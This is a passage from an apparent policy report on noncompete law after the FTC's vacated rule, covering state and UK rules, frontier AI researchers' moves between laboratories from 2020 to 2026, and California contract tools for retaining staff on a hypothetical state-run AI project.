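Two other federal judges then reached different results, which the FTC summarised in its *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026). On 23 July a judge in Pennsylvania refused a request from a tree-care company, ATS, to block the rule while its case continued. On 15 August a judge in Florida granted a similar request from a property company, but blocked the rule only for that company. He thought the rule probably violated the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of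 great economic or political importance. Both rulings were preliminary and did not settle whether the rule was lawful.

Brown ruled on 20 August 2024, in *Ryan LLC v. Federal Trade Commission*. The main dispute was about two provisions of the 1914 Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 5 directs the FTC to prevent unfair methods of competition. It describes a procedure in which the agency holds a hearing about a particular company and can order it to stop, with penalties if it disobeys. Section 6(g) lets the agency classify corporations and make "rules and regulations for the purpose of carrying out" the statute. The FTC argued that noncompetes were an unfair method of competition under section 5, so it could use section 6(g) to forbid them all at once.

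Brown held that the agency had no power to make substantive rules about unfair competition, meaning rules that tell private businesses what they may do. Section 5 provides for case-by-case enforcement, and she described most of the powers in section 6 as "investigatory or ministerial". She thought it unlikely that Congress had hidden a power to regulate the whole economy among them.

The FTC's position had some legal support. Its rule appeared to be a regulation for carrying out section 5, and a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had accepted in 1973 that the agency could make substantive rules in at least some circumstances, although that decision did not bind Brown in Texas. The FTC largely stopped making such rules soon after the 1973 decision, according to Foley & Lardner's *Five Takeaways From the FTC's Decision to Abandon the Noncompete Rule*. Fifty years of disuse made it harder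 to persuade judges that Congress had clearly granted a power to cancel millions of contracts. Judges elsewhere do not have to follow Brown's decision.

Brown also found the rule arbitrary and capricious, meaning that the FTC had not adequately justified it. She called it "unreasonably overbroad without a reasonable explanation" (Bass, Berry & Sims, *Federal Court Blocks FTC Non-Compete Rule Nationwide*) and criticised its "one-size-fits-all approach with no end date" (NIADA, *FTC drops appeal, vacate non-compete ban*). She reasoned that evidence of harm from some noncompetes did not justify banning nearly all of them.

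The second objection has some merit. Few of the studies measured a complete ban, and some found that noncompetes encourage employers to train their staff. The FTC answered that exceptions would leave workers unsure of their rights and afraid of a lawsuit. The later experiment with freelance recruiters suggests that this fear can affect people even when a clause is void. A future commission might overcome the objection with a narrower rule and a fuller explanation, but if Brown was right about section 6(g), even the best-supported rule would be unlawful.

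### What it means to set a rule aside

In August, Brown ordered vacatur, which removes a regulation's legal effect. Her July order had only stopped the FTC from enforcing the rule against the companies and business groups in the case. The August order was "nationwide in scope and not party-specific", as Paul, Weiss' *FTC Non-Compete Clause Rule Is Set Aside by Court* (2024) explained, so the rule could not take effect against anyone, including employers in Pennsylvania, where the judge had declined to block it.

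After the court vacated the FTC's rule, each state's law continued to apply, so noncompetes remained void in California. The FTC could still bring a case against an individual employer under section 5.

### The end of the appeals

The FTC appealed against the Texas and Florida rulings, but control of the agency changed when Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. The government asked for a 120-day pause in March and another 60 days in July, according to Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025). On 5 September, with the second pause about to expire, the commissioners voted three to one to drop both appeals and accept that the rule was void. The majority were Mark Meador, Melissa Holyoak and the new chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Holyoak and Ferguson had voted against the rule in 2024.

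Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the rule's illegality "patently obvious". But he also said noncompetes could be "pernicious" and could severely limit people's ability to earn a living. He criticized the previous commission for spending thousands of hours on a doomed regulation while bringing only four noncompete cases in four years, all of which settled. He promised to sue individual employers and leave legislation to Congress and the states.

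Ferguson also said that the rule had overridden the laws of all fifty states. That exaggerates its effect on California, because the rule displaced only state laws that conflicted with it. California also banned noncompetes, and the state's own penalties and lawsuits would have continued under the rule.

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter cast the only vote against dropping the appeals. Slaughter (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, argued that the rule deserved a proper defence and that the majority was replacing protection for nearly all workers with "a one-off settlement and a request for information". She also objected that, by giving up in court, the majority was avoiding the public comment that an agency must normally seek before repealing a regulation.

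Her first objection is stronger than her second. An appeals court might have restored the rule, and by withdrawing its appeal the FTC left a single trial judge's decision in place. The second is weaker because that judge had already set the rule aside, so there was little left to repeal. The clerk of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit dismissed *Ryan, L.L.C. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) on 8 September at the agency's request. On 12 February 2026 the FTC deleted the rule from the federal code without inviting comment, saying it was only conforming the text to the courts' decisions. Neither the Supreme Court nor any appeals court has decided whether the agency had the power to make the rule.

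### Case by case since September 2025

The day before the vote, the FTC announced its first case under the new approach, ordering Gateway, the country's largest pet cremation business, to stop enforcing noncompetes against nearly 1,800 workers. The agency also asked the public for information about noncompetes and soon sent warning letters to large healthcare employers and staffing firms. In December 2025 it took action against Adamas, a building services contractor whose contracts penalised its customers for hiring its janitors, security guards and front desk staff, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Steps Up Targeted Enforcement Against Employee Noncompetes*. These no-hire agreements were between businesses, so they restricted workers who had not agreed to them.

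The largest case so far concerns Rollins, the pest-control company that owns Orkin. Its noncompetes typically barred people from working in pest control within 75 miles of one of its branches for two years, and it had sent hundreds of threatening letters to former employees. In April 2026 the FTC proposed an order that would free more than 18,000 people from these agreements, and wrote to 13 other pest-control companies. The order would last ten years and would not cover directors, officers and some other senior leaders, according to Bricker Graydon's *Federal Trade Commission Targets Broad Non-compete Agreements*.

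Together, the Gateway and Rollins orders cover about 20,000 people, roughly one in 1,500 of the 30 million the rule was meant to reach. The warning letters may have led other employers to drop their noncompetes, but nobody has published a count.

This approach is unlikely to help AI researchers much. The cases have mainly involved modestly paid workers who had no chance to negotiate. According to Business Law Today's *The FTC’s Latest Actions Aimed at Worker Noncompetes*, the FTC is most concerned about noncompetes that last longer than one or two years, extend beyond the employer's market or cover unrelated work. A one-year clause that keeps a highly paid scientist from training models for a direct competitor has none of these features. In a statement on the Rollins case, Ferguson (2026) repeated that some noncompetes are lawful and can help competition. The agency's priorities could still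 change, since Meador called in September 2026 for wider use of its own powers against unfair competition, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*.

Congress could avoid the dispute over the FTC's powers by passing a ban itself. The Workforce Mobility Act, which senators from both parties reintroduced in 2025, would prohibit most noncompetes nationwide. Earlier versions of the bill failed, and employers in states without bans still rely on state law.

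### The states where laboratories are, or might go

On 23 March 2026, Washington State's governor signed a law that will void all noncompetes with employees and independent contractors from 30 June 2027, including those already in force. Until then, California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma are the only states with comparable bans, according to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon are both based in or near Seattle, so the law will affect many people who work on AI.

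Until that date, Washington's older law applies. It voids noncompetes for employees who earn less than $126,858.83 in 2026, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026). Most AI researchers earn more than that, and for them courts presume that a restriction longer than 18 months is too long. If a researcher leaves a Seattle company on 1 January 2027 with an 18-month noncompete, it would ordinarily keep her from joining a rival until the middle of 2028, but the new law will void it after six months. The new law exempts lawsuits that employers file before it takes effect, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Washington State Bans Almost All Noncompetes* (2026), so her old employer would have a reason to sue quickly.

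The new law also explicitly bars employers from making someone repay or forfeit compensation for taking up a lawful job or business, as Parsons Behle's *Washington State Noncompete Ban to Take Effect June 30, 2027* explains. California's statute is less explicit on this point, and the protection there comes from the *Muggill* decision.

New York has come close to banning noncompetes but has not done so. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a broad bill in December 2023. In 2025 the state senate passed a narrower bill that would have let employers keep using noncompetes for people earning $500,000 or more, so it would not have protected many frontier AI researchers. New York judges apply the rule of reason, so a laboratory may be able to enforce a reasonable noncompete against a researcher in its Manhattan office.

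Texas, where Elon Musk has moved the headquarters of Tesla and SpaceX, is friendlier to employers. Texas courts have enforced reasonable noncompetes since at least 1899, according to Brown's opinion. A state statute now requires a noncompete to have reasonable limits on time, place and type of work, and to be connected to another valid agreement. In 2011 the Texas Supreme Court held that a grant of stock options could provide that connection. AI laboratories give their staff much of their pay in equity, so they could easily meet this condition.

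Massachusetts has kept its compromise statute, which the FTC's rule would have overridden for everyone except some senior executives.

Florida moved in the opposite direction with its CHOICE Act, which has been in force since 1 July 2025 and lets companies bind well-paid staff for up to four years. *Enhanced Noncompetition Bill Becomes Law in Florida* (Adams, 2025) describes two kinds of agreement. Under a garden leave agreement, the employee gives notice of up to four years and receives her full salary and benefits throughout. Under a noncompete, an employee who has left may not work for a competitor, and the employer does not have to keep paying her.

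The employer must advise her in writing that she may consult a lawyer, and give her at least seven days to review the noncompete. She must also acknowledge in writing that she will receive confidential information or customer relationships. Any part of the notice period when she does not work counts towards the four years, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Florida CHOICE Act*. A laboratory could therefore keep a researcher at home for one year on full pay, then keep her out of rival laboratories for another three without paying her.

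The act also covers people who live elsewhere but work for a Florida employer, so it could conflict directly with California's law. A laboratory that moved to Florida would still have to persuade people to sign a noncompete. Someone with an offer from San Francisco has little reason to risk four years away from AI research unless the pay is extraordinary.

### What researchers lost

The loss of the federal rule changes very little for someone who has always worked in California. State law already voids her noncompete and lets her sue over it. The FTC rule would not have given her another right to sue, because only the commission can enforce the statute the rule was based on.

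The rule's failure most hurts Californians who arrive with a valid noncompete from another state. The FTC had pointed to choice-of-law clauses as one reason states could not deal with noncompetes effectively on their own. Under the rule, it would not have mattered whether a Boston laboratory sued in Massachusetts or its former researcher sued first in California. An ordinary researcher would have benefited, but Hermalyn, the DraftKings executive, might not have, because he had signed before the rule and may have counted as a senior executive.

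Researchers at Google DeepMind in London would have gained less. The rule could have covered a foreign employer's noncompete only if the agreement restricted work in the United States and the court applied American law. A British court would probably have applied its own law.

The ban's failure most affects researchers who stay in Massachusetts, New York, Texas or Florida, where a noncompete can still stop them from joining a rival in the same city. The same is true in Washington until the end of June 2027. A laboratory's choice of state therefore still affects how easily it can keep staff from leaving for rivals, and a private contractor running part of a government project outside California could use noncompetes that would be void in San Francisco.

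## How frontier AI researchers have changed employers, 2020 to 2026

Many well-known AI researchers have switched laboratories since 2020, some more than once. But most people who join a leading laboratory seem to stay for at least two years, and the share who leave varies a good deal between laboratories.

### What the figures show

Government surveys do not count frontier AI researchers separately, so the figures come from companies that collect public career profiles. The best-known figures are from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and uses the same data to help them hire. It found that, among people each laboratory had hired at least two years earlier, the share still there at the end of their second year ranged from 80 percent at Anthropic to 64 percent at Meta.

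The dates come from people's own LinkedIn profiles, which can be wrong or incomplete. SignalFire counted all employees, so the figures include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers. Meta's figure covers the whole company, because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire left out xAI because the company had not operated for the whole study period, 2023 and 2024.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the newest figures, which come from Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It excluded managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, so its data are closer to the frontier researchers covered here, though it may have missed some people. It reported how many people each company hired for every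 one who left.

| Laboratory | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | People hired for each one who left (Zeki) | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | no figure |

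Zeki's ratio is easy to misread because a fast-growing laboratory will have a high ratio even if many people leave. Suppose two laboratories each have 100 researchers and each loses 10 in a year. If one hires 20 and the other hires 220, their ratios are 2 and 22, although they lost the same share of their staff.

The growth rates allow a rough correction. If Anthropic's research staff grew by 152 percent in 2025, a ratio of 22 means that about 7 people left for every 100 who were there at the start of the year, compared with about 21 for OpenAI. SignalFire's figures imply that about 11 percent of Anthropic's recruits and 18 percent of OpenAI's left each year, so the two sources are reasonably consistent in showing that Anthropic keeps more of its people. The calculation does not work for DeepMind because its ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2 in the third quarter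 of 2026, and an average growth rate is a poor guide to any one year of such a steep fall.

None of these rates is high by Californian standards. At the monthly rate of job changes that Fallick and colleagues measured in the 1990s, a computer company in the state would have kept about 52 percent of its staff for two years. That estimate counts only moves to other employers as departures, whereas SignalFire counted everyone who left, so a like-for-like comparison would probably make the laboratories look even more stable. However, SignalFire's data end before the bidding for AI researchers peaked in the summer of 2025. Its next report, SignalFire (2026), did not update the laboratory figures, but found that about 9 percent of engineers at twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, were leaving.

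According to SignalFire, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire did not publish the number of people behind these ratios, so eight to one could mean 80 people and 10, or 8 and 1. The ratios may also partly reflect size, because the larger laboratories had more people who could leave. Zeki found that of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. At least 60 percent therefore went to direct competitors, the kind of move a noncompete forbids.

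The academic study *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* used keywords in job titles and descriptions to identify AI jobs in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, then tracked people who moved between firms from 2010 to 2022. The 10 percent of firms that hired the most people from other firms made 56 percent of such hires in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022.

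Yet the firms at the centre of the AI network changed often. In the United States, about 73 percent of them kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91 percent for other kinds of work. The study defines AI work so broadly that Walmart and General Motors are among the ten most central American firms. It therefore describes the wider market from which the laboratories recruit, and its data end in 2022.

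### How researchers and teams move

Some groups leave together to start a rival. Anthropic began this way in 2021, after senior employees left OpenAI over disagreements about safety. jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, writes in the essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the decision looked economically irrational until it succeeded. In Boston, a valid noncompete could have delayed the group for up to a year.

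Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left Google DeepMind in August 2026 to start a company called Discovery Loop. Dean was Google DeepMind's chief scientist and had worked at Google for 27 years.

Other researchers move because a competitor offers them a lot of money. In 2025 Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million, and yearly pay of at least that much, to staff a new superintelligence group, according to Fortune (2025). Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed the figure, and Tulloch turned the offer down at the time.

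Several others refused too, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said they would not match such offers. OODA Loop reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought matching them would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta had not approached.

Meta hired many of the people it wanted. By August 2026, according to The Next Web, some of its most prized recruits had left, several of them for OpenAI.

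In a third method, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its founders and some of its staff, while the start-up carries on without them. Google made such a deal with Character.AI in 2024, mainly to rehire Noam Shazeer, who had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Shazeer had left Google in 2021, after it refused to release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded Character.AI. Google paid about $2.7 billion, according to TMTPost's *Two Legends Lost in Three Days* (2026, in Chinese), and made him joint leader of Gemini, its main family of models.

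On 18 June 2026, less than two years after his return, Shazeer announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. It is unclear whether California's sale-of-business exception covers deals like the one that brought him back. If a founder only licenses the technology and takes a job, the exception probably does not apply. If the founder also sells shares, the buyer has a better argument that it applies, but the buyer may not have acquired the business that a noncompete would protect. This is an inference from the statute's wording, not settled law.

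Shazeer's move was one of several notable ones in 2026. In January three leaders left Thinking Machines, and OpenAI quickly hired them. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that the departures from the start-up "have more to do with money than otherwise". Stock options in a young laboratory are riskier than stock in Google or Meta, which employees can sometimes sell within months. OpenAI and Anthropic had also begun to discuss going public. One of the three, Barret Zoph, had left OpenAI again by June, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

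Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May. A day after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structure of proteins, announced that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. In the summer, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder of Thinking Machines to leave the company in a year. Reports that she was returning to OpenAI followed within days, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

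California employers cannot delay such moves, and some have turned to trade secret lawsuits, a trend lawyers describe in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Apple has sued OpenAI, and in August 2026 it said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its confidential information when they moved to OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI has since filed its own case, alleging that an employee showed Apple's senior leaders 1,000 files about an unreleased product, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Open AI trades lawsuit puts spotlight on competitor hiring* (2026).

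### DeepMind's noncompetes in London

Google DeepMind is based in London, where employers can enforce a reasonable noncompete. TechRepublic reported in April 2025 that the company held some staff to noncompetes of several months, especially people working on important projects such as Gemini, and put some senior researchers on a year of paid garden leave.

The complaint was therefore more about lost time than lost income. One former employee told Business Insider that a year is "forever in AI" and asked who would want to hire somebody who could not start for that long. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had gone to lead AI work at Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and noncompetes. He called the practice an abuse of power and urged people not to sign such contracts. Some of those staff were also asking him for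 jobs, so he had an interest in the matter as a competing employer.

Google replied that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used noncompetes "selectively" to protect its legitimate interests, given the sensitivity of the work. It did not say how many people the clauses covered, so the number might be a few dozen or several hundred.

About five million British workers have noncompetes, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025). English courts judge these agreements by a test of reasonableness much like the one in Massachusetts. A researcher could argue that a one-year noncompete is too long because most of what she knows will be out of date well before it ends. DeepMind could answer that learning how it trains Gemini even six months early would greatly help a rival. DeepMind pays researchers during their noncompetes, so few are likely to pay for a lawsuit to settle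 the question.

### Where British reform stands

In May 2023 British ministers announced a three-month cap on noncompetes but never enacted it, according to DLA Piper's *Working paper seeks views on options to reform non-competes in employment contracts*. In November 2025 a new government published a working paper with several options. Mondaq lists a limit on length, a complete ban, and a ban below a certain salary, either alone or with a three-month cap for people paid more.

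A noncompete ban limited to lower-paid workers would not help AI researchers, because they earn far more than any likely threshold. A three-month cap on noncompetes would free a senior researcher nine months earlier than a one-year clause. Only a complete ban would give her roughly the position she would have in California.

In February 2026, the CMA, Britain's competition authority, argued for noncompete reform, saying that labour mobility helps economic growth. In September, Inherent Labs, an AI start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter calling for an end to noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. Sizov (2026) reports in *Britain Plans to Scrap Noncompete Rules That Angered AI Start-ups* (in Ukrainian) that twenty founders signed it.

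On 9 October 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation on noncompetes, saying some companies had gone "too far" in their use of restrictive practices (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which 'trap' workers to be prevented under new law*). Lobby groups for finance and consulting soon asked him to reform noncompetes instead of abolishing them (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). The Budget later that month did little to clarify the plan, experts told Law360 (*Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*). On 5 November, *Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) still described the proposals as upcoming. The reasonableness test continues to apply until Parliament passes a law.

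Even a complete ban on noncompetes might change little at DeepMind if it still allowed garden leave. Ward-Brennan (2026) predicted in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that firms would use more of it. The UK government seems aware of the problem, since the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it would also look at long notice periods.

### What the London comparison can show

Noncompetes do not seem to have been the main thing that kept researchers in place. In SignalFire's figures, DeepMind kept 78 percent of its recruits for two years, a higher share than OpenAI but slightly lower than Anthropic, which could not enforce a noncompete against its San Francisco staff. Zeki's data show DeepMind's position getting much worse between 2023 and 2026, while it was using noncompetes. The clauses did not prevent a large shift towards competitors, though the shift might have been larger without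 them.

The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, lists 29 authors, 13 of whom had left the company by August 2026. Nolan describes these losses as heavy. Over five years, they average about 11 percent a year, almost the same as the rate that SignalFire's figure implies for DeepMind as a whole.

It is hard to conclude more than this because the laboratories differ in many other ways. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the appeal of owning stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Some had joined to do open-ended science but ended up improving a commercial product. DeepMind had also tightened its publication rules, with a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. This made it less attractive to people who wanted to publish, and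 an employer that lost its scientific appeal would lose staff under any employment law.

Pay and mission are hard to separate as reasons for staying or leaving, even in California. According to jhallard, many of the most important researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so another million matters less to them than mission, prestige and interesting problems. That might explain why some people turned Meta down and why Anthropic keeps so many of its staff. But the engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out, in The Next Web's account, that Anthropic reportedly also pays more than any other AI laboratory, so its high retention could come from either pay or mission.

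Access to computing power also affects who leaves. DeepMind researchers can use Google's vast supply of chips, which few start-ups can match. This gives them a reason to stay, but a weaker one when investors will fund a new laboratory. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, left in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, and the company raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Silver had been on sabbatical for some months before leaving, according to Fortune (2026).

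Garden leave could also make DeepMind's retention look better than it was and make departures appear up to a year late in Zeki's data. People on garden leave are still employees and may not have updated their LinkedIn profiles, so a researcher who resigned in January and then spent a year at home could still appear as a DeepMind employee in August. The published figures also combine DeepMind's staff in London with those in California.

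Comparing DeepMind's researchers in London and California would be much more informative, because they have the same employer and broadly the same mission and access to chips, but work under different employment law. If Britain banned noncompetes, an economist could measure how much departures rose in London compared with California, much as Balasubramanian and colleagues did with Hawaii's ban. Google has the necessary records but little reason to publish them.

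For now, the law's clearest effect is on how soon people can start work elsewhere. The leaders of Thinking Machines moved to OpenAI almost at once, while a senior researcher in London may have to wait a year. That delay hurts researchers, and it hurts start-ups more because they may need their first engineers immediately and cannot easily keep a job open for twelve months.

### Whether free movement speeds up AI or makes it safer

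Gilson saw the movement of engineers as good for a region because it spreads know-how. For someone who fears that AI companies are moving too fast to be careful, that spread is a drawback. In jhallard's view, what a handful of researchers know can determine whether a laboratory is at the frontier or in the middle of the pack. If such people can change employers in a week, a laboratory that finds a better way to train models will soon lose its lead, and it will have less time for safety testing before a rival catches up.

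Publication rules may have made hiring a more important way for knowledge to spread between AI labs. When DeepMind holds back a paper for six months, competitors can still hire someone who worked on the project and has a sense of which approaches are worth trying. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) also treat the movement of key people as one of the routes by which frontier AI has developed, and their cases include the founding of xAI and Mistral AI. Supporters of noncompete reform in Britain also connect mobility with AI development, which they welcome. Matt Miller, a venture capitalist quoted by Sizov, thinks ending noncompetes will help bring Britain to the front of the AI industry.

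Meta's experience is the strongest evidence against the idea that know-how simply moves with people. It hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind and had enormous computing power, yet jhallard judged in early 2026 that it had still not regained a place among the top American laboratories. The essay argues that a successful team depends on a particular combination of researchers, leaders and resources, which a competitor cannot reproduce by hiring people one at a time. This is only one case, and Meta might have fallen further behind without its recruits, but it suggests that a single departure spreads less know-how than is assumed by either those who welcome such moves or those who worry about them.

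The broader evidence still suggests that researchers' freedom to change employers speeds up AI progress somewhat. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei found that states produced fewer patents after they made noncompetes easier to enforce. Economists usually cite that finding in favour of free movement, but if it also holds for AI, the value of faster progress depends on whether safety work can keep up.

Safety researchers have also changed employers. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 because he was concerned that OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* reports that Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models respond to people with mental health problems, went to work under Leike in January 2026. Such moves spread safety methods between companies. They may also put some pressure on the old employer, because a company that ignores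 its safety staff can lose them to a competitor.

When safety researchers leave a laboratory, it has fewer people to work on safety, and it may be the laboratory that needs them most. If they gather in one company, the others could become more careless. Safety methods can also spread through published papers, without anyone changing jobs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and built a laboratory that other safety researchers wanted to join, but they also added a strong competitor to the AI race.

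None of the studies of job changes measured an effect on AI safety, so whether the ban helps or harms safety on balance is a matter of judgement. Enforcing noncompetes would be an indiscriminate way to slow competition between AI labs, because a clause that delayed an expert in training larger models could also have kept the safety researcher Jan Leike from joining Anthropic for a year.

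## Whether a contract could tie California staff to a state-run project

Suppose the US government pays a private company in San Francisco to build its most capable AI, and the company can use only ordinary contracts to keep its researchers. Noncompetes are void in California, and the company may not include one in a contract. It could instead hire people for a fixed number of years, or pay them to stay at home for a while after they resign. If the government bought the laboratory outright, it could also ask staff who sold it their shares to promise not to compete. California allows each of these to some degree, but no court there appears to have applied any of them to an AI researcher. The conclusions below about researchers are therefore inferred from cases about actors, singers, doctors and executives.

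### A fixed term of up to seven years

Most American employees can resign at any time, but someone on a fixed-term contract breaches it by leaving early. Section 2855 of the California Labor Code lets an employer enforce such a contract for no more than seven years from the day the employee starts work.

The leading case on the limit involved the film star Olivia de Havilland. Warner Bros. hired her in 1936 for a year, with options to extend the contract for six more. When she refused roles, the studio suspended her without pay and added the lost time to the end of the contract. By 1943 it was claiming another 25 weeks. In *De Haviland v. Warner Bros. Pictures* (1944; the court misspelled her name), the California Court of Appeal held that the law meant seven calendar years, so she had been free since 5 May 1943. It also held that employees cannot waive the limit, because otherwise anyone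 who signed a longer contract would waive it by signing and the law would protect nobody.

A project therefore could not stop the seven-year clock while a researcher was on leave. It is less clear whether a new contract signed before the old one expires starts another seven years. In *Warner Bros. v. Nelson*, a history of these Hollywood disputes, Broderick (2021) describes an argument that it should do so only if the employee has first had a chance to test her value on the open market. The question has little practical importance for AI, since seven years is longer than Anthropic has existed.

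A fixed term also binds the employer. Under California law, an employer can dismiss a fixed-term employee only for wilful breach of duty, habitual neglect or incapacity. A project that lost its funding after a year might therefore owe its researchers money for the rest of their terms.

### What the company could recover

If a researcher leaves early, no court will order her back to work. Forcing an unwilling employee to work would violate the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Beverly Glen Music, Inc. v. Warner Communications, Inc.* (1986). Broderick adds that such an order is hard to enforce and that people work badly under compulsion.

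The company could sue her for damages, but it would have to prove what her departure had cost. Hollywood studios found this difficult. When de Havilland went to court, Warner Bros. considered claiming damages for four films she had refused to make. According to the studio's records, which Broderick examined, all four had made a profit without her. Her replacements had cost $57,690, which was $2,475 less than the studio would have paid her.

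A state-run project might find it even harder than a company would to prove damages when a researcher leaves in breach of contract. If the project had no products to sell, it could not claim lost profits, and its main loss would be delay, which has no market price. If it found a replacement, it could claim the extra cost.

The company also could not avoid the problem by writing a fixed sum into the contract, because California's 2025 law on charges for leaving would probably void that term. It is an open question whether the same law limits the damages a judge can award for breaking a fixed-term contract.

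### Barring her from other work

Courts can also put pressure on someone who breaks a contract by leaving, by forbidding them to work elsewhere. In an 1852 English case, a judge could not make a singer perform at one opera house but could forbid her to sing at another. California's legislature rejected such orders in 1872, then allowed them in 1919 for people with special talents who earned at least $6,000 a year, roughly $100,000 in today's money.

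Under the current rule, section 3423 of the California Civil Code, the contract must be in writing, and the employee's services must be of a "special, unique, unusual, extraordinary, or intellectual character" that gives them a value money cannot adequately replace. A contract made since 1994 must also guarantee at least $9,000 in the first year, $12,000 in the second and $15,000 in each later year, and from the fourth year the employer must also have paid certain extra amounts. An employer whose contract falls short can still qualify if it has actually paid ten times the minimum, which is $90,000 for the first year or $360,000 over the first three. It may top up the pay just before it goes to court.

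Anita Baker, the singer in *Beverly Glen*, avoided an injunction because her record company had not guaranteed her even $6,000 a year. Any AI laboratory would easily meet the pay requirement, so the dispute would be over whether the researcher was unique.

The rule also applies outside entertainment. In *Motown Record Corp. v. Brockert* (1984), the California Court of Appeal remarked that it could affect "virtually any enterprise" whose employees provide such services. But if someone else can do the job, damages are enough, because a court can work out the cost of a replacement. The rule might well cover the person who leads the training of a laboratory's largest model, but probably not one of forty engineers who maintain the laboratory's software.

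The company would no doubt write into every contract that the work was special and unique. Fox, the film company, did so for a vice president of promotions, according to the Los Angeles County Superior Court's ruling in *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation v. Netflix, Inc.* (2019). A judge would be unlikely to treat that wording as conclusive.

Even a unique researcher could object that the order was in effect a noncompete. The company's best answer is that the order would last only for the period she had agreed to work, and section 16600 generally does not stop employers from restricting current employees. She could reply that she had already resigned, and that since 2024 the statute has required judges to read the ban broadly. Both arguments are reasonable, and the courts do not seem to have chosen between them.

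The court in *Beverly Glen* thought the only purpose of such an order was to press the employee to come back, because the old employer gains nothing if she stays away. A government that feared a rival laboratory would gain a good deal from keeping a researcher idle, but a judge might see an order sought for that reason as the kind of restraint that section 16600 forbids.

### Going after the new employer

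The company could also sue the rival that hired her. Inducing someone to break a valid contract is a wrong in itself, even when the aim is only to compete.

Fox relied on this rule against Netflix. Marcos Waltenberg, Fox's vice president of promotions, had agreed to stay until the end of 2016, and Tara Flynn, another Fox executive, until November 2017. Netflix knew about both agreements when it hired the two executives in 2016. It roughly doubled their salaries, paid for their lawyers and promised to cover any claim that Fox brought against them.

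Fox had the same trouble with damages as Warner Bros. It had given Waltenberg's job to a lower-paid colleague and may have saved money. Fox offered to accept one dollar for each executive, but the trial judge would not award even that without a trial on whether Fox had lost anything, and Fox dropped its damages claims. The judge did, however, order Netflix not to solicit Fox employees who had valid fixed-term contracts, or to induce them to break those contracts. The California Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp. v. Netflix* (2021).

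Netflix had argued that Fox used its contracts to trap people. Some Fox executives admitted using fixed terms to "lock in" staff, and Fox made raises and promotions conditional on signing. The appeals court did not object, because Waltenberg and Flynn were experienced executives who had negotiated their terms, and the judges thought the pair had given up some freedom in return for security.

The order did not stop anyone from leaving, however. The California Court of Appeal stressed that Fox's employees could still go to Netflix mid-contract, at the risk of a claim for damages, and that Netflix could hire those who approached it without being induced. The judges used this point to reconcile their decision with *Beverly Glen*, in which the record company had asked for an order to keep Warner from employing Baker at all. The court in that case refused because the company could not use an order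 against her new employer to get a result it could not get against Baker directly.

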